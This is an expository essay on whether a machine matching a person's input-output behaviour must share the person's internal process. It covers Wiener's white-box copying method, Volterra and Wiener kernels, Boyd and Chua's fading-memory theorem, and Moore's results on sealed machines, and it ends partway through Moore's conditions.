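# Behavioural equivalence: whether a machine that matches a person's outputs must share the person's internal process

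## What it means for a machine to behave like a person

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Engineers rely on this idea when they replace a part with one of a different design, and philosophers of mind have argued about it for most of a century. Suppose a machine gives the same outputs as a particular person for every input that person could realistically encounter. Must it also share the person's internal process? If not, does the difference affect whether the machine thinks or is conscious? The evidence comes from fields including mathematics, philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

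### Machines, states and black boxes

The most useful definition of a machine for this purpose comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His *God and Golem, Inc* defines a machine as a device that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones, rather than as a source of power. A message is a sequence of quantities, such as voltages, which may vary continuously or come in separate steps. Each output depends on the inputs up to that moment, possibly all of them.

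A brain fits this definition. The philosopher Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes it as having an input surface (the sensory neurons, which take signals from the body), an output surface (the motor neurons, which send signals to the body) and internal wiring between them.

The input-output behaviour of a machine is the rule that gives its output for every history of inputs. If time runs in steps, the rule is a function F:

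output at time t = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the inputs so far. F covers histories that never occur. A pocket calculator has a definite output for 8,417 × 266 even if nobody ever keys it in. If a system is partly random, as people may be, F gives a probability for each possible output. Pelczar prefers to describe a brain's dispositions in this form, as the probability of a given state of the output surface, given the state of the input surface a moment earlier.

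Because the output can depend on past inputs, the machine needs a state, which is whatever it retains from those inputs that affects its later outputs. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a small example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The lever is the input, the lamp is the output and the position is the state. While the lamp is dark, an onlooker cannot tell which of the two dark positions the wheel is in, but the position determines whether the next click will light the lamp.

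Two tables describe this machine completely:

next state = g(state, input)
output = h(state)

Together, g and h describe the system's internal process, the states and steps that take it from inputs to outputs. Anyone who knows g, h and the starting state can work out F by stepping through the machine on paper. Knowing F is not enough to work out g and h, because different choices of g and h can give the same F.

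A description of a system can also easily leave out part of its state. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gives the example of a pendulum in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. An experimenter releases a 40 cm pendulum from 30° and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, 10°, then −24°. But when the experimenter releases it from 10°, it moves to 3° in a quarter of a second. The same angle leads to different results because the pendulum's state also includes its velocity. Including velocity in the description removes the contradiction.

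A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible to an observer but whose inside is not. The problem of studying such a system arose in electrical engineering. Ashby mentions a literal case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. A clinician who tests the speech of a patient with brain damage is in a similar position, and so is a child working out how to use a door handle. Such an observer has only a record of inputs and outputs in order of time, which Ashby calls a protocol, and must derive any knowledge of the box by reworking that record.

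In a 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener contrasted the black box with a "white box", which an engineer has built to a known plan, and described a method for making a white box copy a black box using only the black box's responses. He called such a copy an operative image, meaning that it performs the functions of the original, whether or not it resembles the original. His example was Pygmalion's statue of Galatea, which was at first only a pictorial image of the woman Pygmalion had in mind and became an operative image when the gods brought it to life.

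### Three grades of likeness

"The machine behaves like the person" can mean things of very different strength.

The weakest sense in which a machine can behave like a person is that its outputs matched the person's on some recorded occasion. Even a simple program can do this. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that searches the typed input for key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, the program finds "father" and returns a question about what else comes to mind about him. A human psychiatrist might well ask the same question. That one line of transcript would not distinguish the program from the psychiatrist, though anyone who set out to probe the program could soon tell the difference.

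A stronger claim is that the machine and the person have the same dispositions over some range of inputs, including inputs that neither has received. Block says that a disposition is, to a first approximation, a perhaps infinite set of conditionals of the form "if input i₁ occurs, the system emits o₁". When he restates Turing's test as a definition of intelligence, he requires sensible replies to verbal inputs "whatever they may be", so that the verdict does not depend on how clever the questioner is.

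Pelczar makes a good case for distinguishing transcripts from dispositions. An atheist who plays a believer on stage may speak and move exactly as a believer would, but off stage the atheist is disposed to deny that God exists. So matching transcripts are fallible evidence of matching dispositions. Partly random systems with identical dispositions may also produce different transcripts, just as two fair coins may give different sequences of heads and tails.

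The strongest claim is that the machine and the person share an internal process. Block shows how two systems can have the same dispositions without sharing a process, using two designs for a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. One design applies its rules directly to the English. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language that makes the logical form explicit, so it can use simpler rules. If both draw the same conclusions from the same sentences, someone who sees only the conclusions cannot tell the designs apart.

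Whether two machines share a process depends on the level of description. Someone could build Turing's wheel in brass or write it as software, and both versions would pass through the same three states in the same order. They share a process in the sense used here, because "internal process" covers the states and steps but not the material. Some philosophers think the material matters too.

### Which inputs, and which outputs

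To behave like a person, a machine usually has to match the person's outputs over the inputs that the person could meet in an actual life, rather than over every conceivable input. This restricts the inputs by length, probability and kind.

The simplest restriction on F is length, since lives and conversations are finite. Block considers all the strings of sentences that people could type within an hour. This set is enormous but finite, because only so many strings of letters can be typed in that time. He argues that the same holds for the senses, because light levels and sound pressures could be rounded finely enough to make no difference to the brain or to behaviour, leaving only a finite number of possible sensory histories in a finite time. If he is right, F restricted to a lifetime is a finite list, at least when behaviour is not random.

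Some histories on that list are much more likely than others. A machine that responds differently from the person only on a history with a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring has a slightly different F, but in practice nobody would ever find out. Whether such a machine "matches" the person depends on whether we judge it by the worst case or the average, and a claim of equivalence should state which.

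The kinds of input in the range include speech, light and touch, but not heating a nerve cell or cutting a wire. Engineers routinely make similar exclusions. Ashby notes that when they call a radio circuit stable, they mean stable against ordinary voltage fluctuations, not lightning strikes. A deliberate disturbance of the system, such as heating it or altering an internal part, is called a perturbation. Experimenters use perturbations to distinguish systems that behave the same under ordinary inputs.

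Even with these limits, the range is much wider than any record of a person's life, because it includes conversations the person could have had but did not.

Whether a machine matches a person's outputs also depends on what counts as an output. Turing's test allows only typed answers, so that appearance and voice don't matter. But typed answers can still include pauses and mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721. If pauses and mistakes count as outputs, a machine that matches this player has to reproduce them. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

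Pelczar's version is far more demanding, because a brain's output surface includes all its motor neurons, so a shrug or a stumble counts as well as words. Any real system has indefinitely many outputs that someone could record, so there is no neutral choice of which to compare. Fewer machines match a person as more outputs are included.

### Three ways to tell odd from even

A simple example shows the difference between behaviour and process. Three devices each receive three binary digits, one at a time, and report whether the number of 1s is odd.

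The flipper stores a single bit, which starts at 0. Each time a 1 arrives, the bit flips. If the bit is 1 at the end, it reports "odd". The adder keeps a running total of the digits, divides it by two at the end and takes the remainder. The reader stores the digits as they come, finds the whole string in a table of eight rows and gives the answer written there.

| String | Flipper: bit after each digit | Adder: total, remainder | Reader: entry in the table |
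|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | even |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | odd |
| 010 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | odd |
| 011 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | even |
| 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | odd |
| 101 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | even |
| 110 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0 | even |
| 111 | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 1 | odd |

The three devices give the same answer for each of the eight strings, so their input-output behaviour is the same for these inputs. Their processes differ, which we can see by stopping each device after two digits. The flipper is then in one of two states. The adder is in one of three, since its total can be 0, 1 or 2. The reader is in one of four, because it stores the digits themselves. Its state after 01 is different from its state after 10, although this difference never affects its output.

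The devices' agreement also depends on the range of inputs. Given a fourth digit, the flipper still works, and so does the adder if its register has room, but the reader has no matching row. Its table would need 16 rows for four digits and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. If time counts as an output, the devices may differ even on three digits, because the flipper has its answer as soon as the last digit arrives, while the reader still has to search. Faults also affect them differently. A misprint in one row of the table makes one of the reader's eight answers wrong, while a bit stuck at 0 makes the flipper output "even" every time, which is wrong for four of the eight strings.

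### Two questions

Whether matching behaviour requires the same process depends on what can be built. The odd-or-even devices show that it doesn't for a trivial task. This doesn't settle the question for a person, whose behaviour might be so rich that very few physically possible devices could produce it.

Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete state machine, meaning any machine that jumps between definite states, so well that a questioner could not tell the two apart. The natural way to do this is to load the original machine's table of state transitions and step through it, and a computer that does so passes through a counterpart of each of the original's states. Turing's argument therefore mainly shows that machines made of different materials can behave the same way, and other arguments are needed to show that machines using different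 processes can too.

Whether having a mind depends on the internal process is a separate question that engineering would not settle. Two people can agree that a machine matches a person's outputs perfectly through a quite different internal process, and still disagree about whether it thinks.

Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. He thought it absurd to settle the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, because that would make it a matter for an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typescript. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In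 a later restatement the machine plays against a man instead of a woman, which is closer to the version now known as the Turing test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's imitation game uses a sample of conversation to judge how a machine is disposed to behave, and it ignores the process behind that behaviour. Turing even wanted to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He conceded that a machine might fail the game because what it does, though it should be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. On that reading, playing well is sufficient for thinking but not necessary.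 The game also sets a weaker requirement than the case this inquiry began with, because the machine only has to pass for a person, not match a particular one.

### Four positions on mind and process

Most philosophers did not follow Turing in dropping the original question. Pelczar arranges their answers from the most liberal to the most demanding.

- Behaviourism is the view that having the right behavioural dispositions is all there is to having a mind.
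- Input-output functionalism is the view that systems whose brains have the same input-output properties have the same mental properties, whatever lies between input and output.
- Mainstream functionalism is the view that a mind also requires the right internal organisation, in whatever material.
- Organicism is the view that a mind like ours requires the biological processes of a living organism.

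Behaviourism and input-output functionalism are similar, but they draw the boundary of the system in different places. A behaviourist considers what the body is disposed to do, while an input-output functionalist considers the signals that enter and leave the brain. The functionalist can therefore credit a completely paralysed person with beliefs, since the person's motor neurons may still respond to sensory neurons as they always did.

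Pelczar, who defends a form of input-output functionalism, regards mainstream functionalism as the dominant view today and the behaviourist and organicist ends of the scale as uncommon. He places Blake Lemoine at the behaviourist end, because the Google engineer concluded in 2022, from talking with the company's language model LaMDA, that it was sentient. He places Block at the organicist end. Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient run mainly on electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this does not matter.

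A philosopher can give different answers for different parts of the mind. Believing that voles are mammals may have different requirements from feeling pain, and Pelczar argues separately for his views of thought and consciousness.

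## Rebuilding a machine from its responses: Wiener's method

Wiener's procedure for making an operative image uses standard electrical parts. He described it in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* and again, with less mathematics, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). If the procedure works, an engineer can match a machine's input-output behaviour without learning anything about its internal process. It is much less clear whether it could work for anything as complicated as a person.

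### Testing a circuit with noise

Engineers already had a good way to characterise linear circuits. A circuit is linear if its response to two inputs added together is the sum of its responses to each alone. A sine wave that enters such a circuit comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, changed only in height and timing. An engineer who measures those two changes at every frequency can predict the circuit's response to any signal, because any signal can be built by adding sine waves.

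This fails for circuits with parts such as rectifiers and voltage limiters. For example, a circuit that squares its input responds to a + b with a² + b² + 2ab, and testing a and b separately would miss the 2ab term. Wiener compared attempts to extend linear methods to such circuits with the last stages of Ptolemaic astronomy, when astronomers kept adding corrections to a fundamentally wrong scheme.

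Wiener proposed random noise as the test signal. The electrons in an electric current arrive irregularly, and an amplifier can turn this irregularity, called the "shot effect", into a strong fluctuating voltage. The fluctuations in one interval are independent of those in any other. Several instrument makers sold shot-effect generators.

Wiener argued that no input carries less information than this noise, so any message in the output must come mainly from the machine. Given enough time, noise also approximates every other signal to any accuracy short of perfection. A long enough record of a machine's response to noise therefore includes its response to something very like a given chord or spoken sentence, although the wait may be extremely long.

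### The white-box procedure

Wiener's white boxes are a standard set of circuits, each of which turns the past of the input into an output voltage by a known formula. The copy is a sum of their outputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. Only the coefficients are unknown, and the engineer finds them as follows:

1. Connect the black box and one white box to the same noise generator.
2. Feed both outputs into a multiplier, which gives their product at each instant.
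3. Average the product over a long time. A condenser can do this, because the voltage across it is proportional to the total charge that has flowed in.
4. Use the average as that white box's coefficient, and go on to the next white box.

To see why this works, write the black box's output y as a sum of white-box outputs:

y = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average under noise. Wiener chose white boxes that are orthogonal, which means that ⟨w₁w₂⟩ = 0 and likewise for every other pair. He also scaled them so that the average square of each output is 1. Multiplying both sides of the equation by w₂ and averaging gives:

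⟨yw₂⟩ = c₁⟨w₁w₂⟩ + c₂⟨w₂²⟩ + c₃⟨w₃w₂⟩ + … = c₂

Every term vanishes except the one the engineer wants. Korenberg and Hunter (1990), in *The Identification of Nonlinear Biological Systems*, illustrate the practical benefit with a panel that has one gain control and one meter for each white box. Because the boxes are orthogonal, turning a control moves only its own meter, so the engineer needs to adjust each control only once. Adding another white box later doesn't change the earlier settings. If the boxes weren't orthogonal, each new one would change the settings of the others, and the engineer would have to solve for all the coefficients together.

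The averages in the derivation run over every noise signal the generator might have produced, and nobody can try them all. Wiener relied on a theorem about ergodic processes, which are random processes whose average over time equals their average over all possible runs. Shot noise is ergodic. Its fluctuations in separate intervals are independent, so one long run amounts to many short experiments in succession. The theorem holds with probability 1, so a generator could in principle produce an unrepresentative signal forever, but the probability of this is zero.

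Wiener pointed out that the engineer need not read the meters, because feedback devices could set all the coefficients at once. A bank of white boxes receiving the same noise as the black box would then adjust itself until it became a working equivalent. He thought this was philosophically similar to how a gene forms other molecules like itself from the material around it. Philosophers and biochemists told him that the two processes had nothing in common, because living matter is organised down to the molecules and reproduces from a template. Wiener accepted that the processes differed in detail, but not that they had nothing in common. He also noticed that the first copy resembles the original only in behaviour, while a copy of that copy also resembles its parent in structure, because both are banks of white boxes.

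### What the white boxes compute

Each of Wiener's white boxes outputs a product of Hermite polynomials in the Laguerre coefficients of the input's past. He told his general readers that this was "quite as specific and quite as complicated as it sounds", but the polynomials and the coefficients serve different purposes, and neither is very hard to understand.

The Laguerre functions summarise the past. The history of an input is a curve rather than a number, and a Laguerre coefficient is a weighted sum over that curve:

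cₖ(t) = ∫ lₖ(τ) x(t − τ) dτ

Here x is the input, τ is how long ago it arrived and lₖ is the weighting function. The first weighting function, √2 e^(−τ), gives most weight to recent input and decreases smoothly for older input. The next, √2 (2τ − 1) e^(−τ), gives very recent and slightly older input opposite signs, so its coefficient depends on how the input has changed. Later functions capture finer detail. Using more coefficients describes the past input more exactly, and a chain of ordinary electrical components can compute these coefficients.

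The Hermite polynomials combine these numbers nonlinearly while keeping the white boxes orthogonal. Plain powers would overlap. With suitably scaled noise, each coefficient c follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and ⟨c × c³⟩ = 3, so a box that computes c³ partly duplicates one that computes c. Subtracting the duplicated part leaves c³ − 3c, and ⟨c(c³ − 3c)⟩ = 3 − 3 = 0. Similarly, c² overlaps with a constant because its average is 1, and subtracting 1 removes the overlap. Apart from scaling, c, c² − 1 and c³ − 3c are the first few Hermite polynomials. A white box may multiply several of them, as in c₀(c₁² − 1).

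### The Volterra and Wiener series

On a computer it is simpler to leave out the Laguerre functions and work directly with inputs at separate time steps. The mathematician Vito Volterra had introduced a suitable series in 1887. In discrete time it reads:

y(t) = h₀ + Σ h₁(τ) x(t−τ) + ΣΣ h₂(τ₁,τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) + …

The functions h₁, h₂ and so on are called kernels, and each is a table of weights. For example, h₁(3) is the weight of the input three steps ago, and h₂(0,1) is a weight for the product of the current input and the one before it. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, call the series a Taylor series with memory. An ordinary Taylor series builds a function from powers of the present input, and Volterra's adds products of inputs from different times.

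Volterra's terms overlap under noise, just as c and c³ do. Wiener regrouped them into orthogonal terms, y = G₀ + G₁ + G₂ + …, for Gaussian noise of variance A:

G₀ = k₀
G₁ = Σ k₁(τ) x(t−τ)
G₂ = ΣΣ k₂(τ₁,τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) − A Σ k₂(τ,τ)

The subtraction in G₂ makes its average zero, so G₂ no longer overlaps with G₀. The regrouping also changes what the kernels mean. Volterra's h₀ is the output when the input is zero, while Wiener's k₀ is the average output when the input is noise. For a circuit that squares its input, h₀ is 0 and k₀ is A.

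In 1965 the engineers Lee and Schetzen showed how to obtain Wiener's kernels by direct correlation. Van Rossum (2015), in *Neural Encoding*, gives the first few formulas in much this form:

k₀ = ⟨y(t)⟩
k₁(τ) = ⟨y(t) x(t−τ)⟩ / A
k₂(τ₁,τ₂) = ⟨(y(t) − k₀) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂)⟩ / 2A²

For order n, one subtracts all the lower terms from the output, multiplies the remainder by n past inputs, averages, and divides by n!Aⁿ. This repeats the white-box procedure, with products of delayed inputs in place of Wiener's circuits. The factor n! is needed because the kernel's table lists the same product once for each possible ordering of its lags.

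### A worked example

Suppose that the black box follows this rule, which the experimenter doesn't know:

y(t) = 2x(t) + 3x(t)x(t−1)

The experimenter feeds in Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so A = 1 and values at different steps are independent. The average of x² is then 1, and the average of any product that contains an odd power of one of the values is 0. The formulas give:

k₀ = 2⟨x(t)⟩ + 3⟨x(t)x(t−1)⟩ = 0
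k₁(0) = 2⟨x(t)²⟩ + 3⟨x(t)²x(t−1)⟩ = 2 + 0 = 2
k₁(1) = 2⟨x(t)x(t−1)⟩ + 3⟨x(t)x(t−1)²⟩ = 0 + 0 = 0
k₂(0,1) = ½ [2⟨x(t)²x(t−1)⟩ + 3⟨x(t)²x(t−1)²⟩] = ½ [0 + 3] = 3/2

By symmetry, k₂(1,0) is also 3/2, and every other entry is 0. The copy is therefore 2x(t) + (3/2)x(t)x(t−1) + (3/2)x(t−1)x(t), which simplifies to the original rule, 2x(t) + 3x(t)x(t−1).

These are the exact averages. With 10,000 steps of recorded noise, the estimate of the coefficient 3 would typically be off by about 0.11, and reducing the error to about 0.01 would take a hundred times as many steps. The entries that should be 0 would also be slightly off.

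The kernels don't show how the black box produces its output. The box might be an amplifier that sets its gain from the previous input, computing x(t) × [2 + 3x(t−1)]. If the inputs are 1 and then 2, the gain becomes 5 and the output is 10. The copy, which has no variable gain, computes 2 × 2 = 4 in one branch and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 in another, then adds them to get 10. The two machines give the same output for every input, so no amount of testing with noise could tell them apart.

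### What Wiener concluded

Wiener wrote that anyone who knows how a machine responds to shot noise thereby knows how it will respond to any input. He also wrote that the structure of a copy built from those responses "may be vastly different" from the original's. All machines with the same operative image give the same responses, and the procedure builds just one of them. Whatever the black box contains, the procedure produces the same bank of white boxes, and only the settings differ.

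Wiener speculated that, because a machine can yield a message and the message can yield another machine, it was conceptually possible to send a human being over a telegraph line. He added that the difficulties far exceeded his ingenuity and that the idea might remain impracticable for as long as the human race exists. He thought it thoroughly realisable for simpler man-made machines, since his procedure did this. The method would produce an operative image of the person at the far end of the line. Wiener did not argue in that passage that this image would be the same person or that it would be conscious.

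### Which machines the method can copy

Wiener claimed that sums of his white boxes could approximate any machine, but he had certain kinds of machine in mind. The black box must be stable, so that it doesn't start oscillating on its own. Its rule must stay the same over time, so that the same input given an hour later produces the same output an hour later, and the influence of old inputs must die away.

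Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, gave this last condition a precise form. A system has fading memory if two inputs that have been close in the recent past produce close outputs now, even if they differed greatly long ago. Formally, there is a weight w(s) that shrinks towards 0 as the elapsed time s grows. For any input u and any tolerance ε there is a δ such that, whenever another input v satisfies

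|u(t−s) − v(t−s)| × w(s) < δ for every s ≥ 0,

the two outputs at time t differ by less than ε.

Boyd and Chua proved that a finite Volterra series can approximate any system with an unchanging rule and fading memory. The error stays below any chosen limit at all times, for every input whose size and rate of change stay within set bounds. They assumed nothing about the system's internal structure. They also showed that the copy can always be built from a set of linear filters that summarises past inputs and a memoryless polynomial that turns the summary into an output. Wiener's Laguerre circuits are one example of such filters. In discrete time, the copy can store the last M inputs and apply a polynomial to them. Systems with fading memory but very different internal structures therefore all have near-copies with the same design, which supports Wiener's remark about structure.

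Boyd and Chua's example of a machine that breaks the condition is a peak-hold circuit, which outputs the largest value it has received so far. If its input is 0 apart from a single pulse of height 1, it outputs 0 before the pulse and 1 from then on. Any Volterra series outputs its constant h₀ before the pulse and returns towards h₀ long afterwards. Because h₀ must differ from 0 or from 1 by at least ½, the error must reach at least ½. The flipper from the odd-or-even example fails in the same way if it runs without limit, because a digit from the distant past affects the answer as much as the latest one. *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, a conference paper of the same year (Boyd and Chua, 1985), described the circuits with fading memory as a very wide class that nevertheless leaves out "truly nonlinear behavior".

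People are in some respects more like the peak-hold circuit than a filter. A child who is told once where the spare key is may still be able to repeat it forty years later. People also learn and age, and van Rossum points out that assuming an unchanging rule excludes adaptation even in single neurons. One could keep the assumption by treating everything a person has learned as part of the person's state, under a rule fixed from birth, but then the memory does not fade.

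This doesn't rule out a copy in principle, because a life is finite. Boyd and Chua cite older theorems that don't require fading memory, as long as the inputs and the approximation cover only a limited stretch of time. But the polynomial may then need input from as far back as the start of that stretch, which for a person means decades of input.

Boyd and Chua proved that an approximation exists whose error is small even in the worst case, but they knew of no general way to find it from measurements of inputs and outputs alone. Wiener's procedure finds a copy from such measurements, but its guarantee is weaker.

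### Accuracy under noise

For a given set of white boxes, Wiener's procedure finds the coefficients that minimise the mean square error, ⟨(y − ŷ)²⟩, where y is the real system's output, ŷ is the copy's output, and the average is taken over the noise. Franz and Schölkopf stress that the approximation holds over the noise process as a whole and not for any single input. If white noise rarely produces a certain kind of input, the real system's response to it can differ drastically from the copy's prediction without much effect on the average.

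Speech is an input of that kind. Neighbouring values of a speech signal resemble each other, and sounds and silences last for many steps, while neighbouring values of white noise are unrelated. A loud, steady input might easily stay above two standard deviations for ten steps in a row. In white noise at a thousand steps a second, such a run would take nearly 900,000 years to appear on average. Recording a person's responses to visual static and hiss would provide very little data about how they answer questions.

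Wiener's claim that a machine's response to noise determines its response to any input therefore needs some qualification. Korenberg and Hunter accept a version in which the response to suitable noise determines the response to other inputs "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. In continuous time, any one exact signal has probability zero, so this version alone guarantees nothing about the response to a particular sentence. But the noise has a positive chance of coming as close as one likes to any continuous signal. If the machine is also continuous, meaning that it responds similarly to similar signals, its responses to noise close to a signal determine its response to that signal. This argument is sound for a machine whose response varies smoothly with its input. It is less useful for a listener for whom a slight change of sound turns "bat" into "pat",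 because the noise would have to come very close to the signal to settle which reply to expect.

The choice of noise also matters. If an experimenter uses a random sequence of +1s and −1s, which is easier to generate than Gaussian noise, a circuit that squares its input will output 1 at every step. Its responses will then be indistinguishable from the constant output of a battery. Korenberg and Hunter warn that, for this reason, tests with binary inputs can miss a whole class of nonlinear behaviour.

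### The number of measurements

The number of values the procedure has to estimate also grows very quickly. If a system's memory covers m time steps, its kernel of order n has (n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!) distinct values, counting different orderings of the same lags only once. The numbers for two memory lengths are as follows.

| Order of kernel | Distinct values, 100 steps of memory | Distinct values, 1,000 steps of memory |
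|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 171,700 | 167,167,000 |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | 41,917,125,250 |
| 5 | 91,962,520 | 8,416,958,750,200 |

If each step lasts one millisecond, a memory of 100 steps covers a tenth of a second. Without further assumptions about the kernel, an experimenter needs at least as many measurements as there are unknown values. Measuring the 92 million values of the fifth-order kernel would therefore take more than 25 hours of noise, even if the recording were perfect. For a memory of one second, it would take about 267 years. Both calculations assume a single input channel, whereas a person has an enormous number of sensory neurons.

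With real recordings, the method needs more than the minimum amount of data. According to Franz and Schölkopf, correlation estimates typically need tens of thousands of input-output pairs to settle, and they become less reliable at longer lags. Korenberg and Hunter add that a biological system may change during a long experiment, which would violate the assumption that its rule is fixed.

Stopping at a low order is reasonable only if the higher kernels are small. In studies of neurons, according to Korenberg and Hunter, terms up to the fifth order often give a good approximation. Van Rossum cautions that biology, unlike physics, has no obvious small quantity that would justify dropping the rest, so the experimenter has to check the copy's accuracy afterwards. A low-order copy can fail completely on the odd-or-even task. If +1 stands for the digit 0 and −1 for the digit 1, the answer for three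 digits is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is −1 when the number of 1s is odd. This product is a single term of order three, and the answer for a hundred digits is likewise a single term of order one hundred. An experimenter who stopped at the fifth order would then find only zeros, although the flipper needs just one bit of storage to do the task.

Later methods made the series easier to fit. One replaces the correlations with regression, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on whatever data the experimenter has, so the input need not be Gaussian noise. Franz and Schölkopf added a shortcut from machine learning. Fitting the series requires only comparisons between pairs of input histories, and for two histories u and v, the sum over all n-fold products of their entries equals (u · v)ⁿ, where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. With 100 steps of memory and n =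 5, the computer does 100 multiplications and takes a fifth power instead of working through ten billion products. The number of unknowns to solve for then equals the number of observations. This makes the computation manageable, but ten thousand observations still cannot determine 92 million independent weights, so the method has to choose one of the many functions that fit the data.

### From the catfish retina to neural networks

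Biologists took up the method as soon as Lee and Schetzen made it practical. In 1968 Sandberg and Stark applied Wiener's analysis to the reflex that narrows the human pupil in bright light. A 1972 study by Marmarelis and Naka, who used white noise to analyse a chain of neurons in the catfish retina, made the method popular. Palm and Pöpel (1985), in *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems*, describe the boom in the 1970s, when white-noise analysis seemed to be a general tool that would yield the most information for the fewest assumptions. Kovačič, Tao and colleagues (2008), in *Theoretical analysis of reverse-time correlation for idealized orientation tuning dynamics*, list applications to the visual systems of insects, horseshoe crabs and cats, and to hearing.

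Doubts about the method had appeared well before Palm and Pöpel reviewed its scope and limitations. In 1977 Palm and Poggio wrote that biological applications had revealed several limitations, which they traced to conceptual and mathematical problems intrinsic to this kind of identification. If they were right, better instruments alone would not have removed those limitations. The approach still remained useful for systems with few inputs and short memories, and series of this kind later became the basis for an experimental implant for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory.

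Many neuroscientists moved to simpler models that assume more about the system. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, acknowledged that Wiener's kernels can in principle describe neurons of any complexity, but found the practical benefits limited because high-order kernels need so much data and are difficult to interpret. The alternative has two stages. The neuron first forms a weighted sum of the recent light intensities, w · s, where s lists the intensities and w the weights. A fixed curve N then converts this one number into a firing rate:

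R(s) = N(w · s)

White noise makes the weights easy to find, because they are proportional to the average stimulus just before the neuron fires. The noise is symmetric, so every stimulus has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of w that drives the neuron just as hard, and the parts of each pair perpendicular to w cancel in the average. Chichilnisky applied this to retinal cells from macaque monkeys, whose responses depended on about the last 200 milliseconds of light. A display with 256 pixels and three colours, shown over 15 time bins, gives 11,520 input values. The model needs 11,520 weights and a curve, whereas a second-order kernel alone would need about 66 million values. But the model is right only for neurons that roughly take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a curve. Van Rossum notes that such methods do well in the early stages of the senses and poorly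 in areas that deal with things like faces.

Artificial neural networks keep this two-stage unit and use many of them side by side. A simple network with one hidden layer computes:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂ · x + b₂) + …

Here σ is a fixed curve, often S-shaped, and training sets the other numbers. By the universal approximation theorem, a network of this form with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. If a machine has fading memory, meaning that only the recent past matters much, Wiener's problem of copying it reduces in discrete time to approximating a continuous function of its last M inputs, and a network can replace the polynomial. *The identification of nonlinear discrete-time fading-memory systems using neural network models* makes this argument and applies the result to noise cancellation in telephone systems.

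Networks replaced kernels for this task largely because their size doesn't have to grow the way kernels do. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has about 102,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 92 million for the fifth-order kernel. Whether 1,000 units are enough depends on the machine being copied, and the theorem gives no general answer. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right settings. Boyd and Chua found the same gap between knowing that a good copy exists and having a way to obtain it.

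Training usually minimises an average error over examples, much as Wiener's procedure minimises an average error over noise, and it can also miss rare inputs. Unlike noise, though, the examples can come from the inputs the machine ordinarily meets, so a copy of a person can be trained on recorded conversation. Wiener's contemporary, the physicist Dennis Gabor, had already taken this approach with a scheme that averaged over past records of the actual inputs. The drawback is that nobody chooses what the hidden units of a trained network compute, whereas Wiener knew what each white box computed before he connected it.

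## What matching behaviour proves about the inside

A copy trained on examples may match the original in every test so far and still differ on the next input. Even if the two always matched, the copy might work quite differently inside. Mathematicians have exact results on both points, mostly about machines far simpler than a person.

### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward F. Moore studied very simple black boxes. Like Turing's wheel, his machines move in steps and have finitely many states, inputs and outputs.

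Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. If the longest run lasted 1,000 steps, for example, a second machine could match the original for those steps and use a counter to change its output at step 1,001. Testing many identical copies with different inputs doesn't help, because one of the runs is still the longest.

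The counter needs extra states, however, so a limit on the number of states changes the result. Moore showed that one finite experiment can identify a machine, apart from the names of its states, under these conditions:

- The machine is deterministic, and the experimenter knows how many states it has and what its possible inputs and outputs are.
- From any state, some sequence of inputs leads to any other state.
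- No two states respond identically to every future sequence of inputs.

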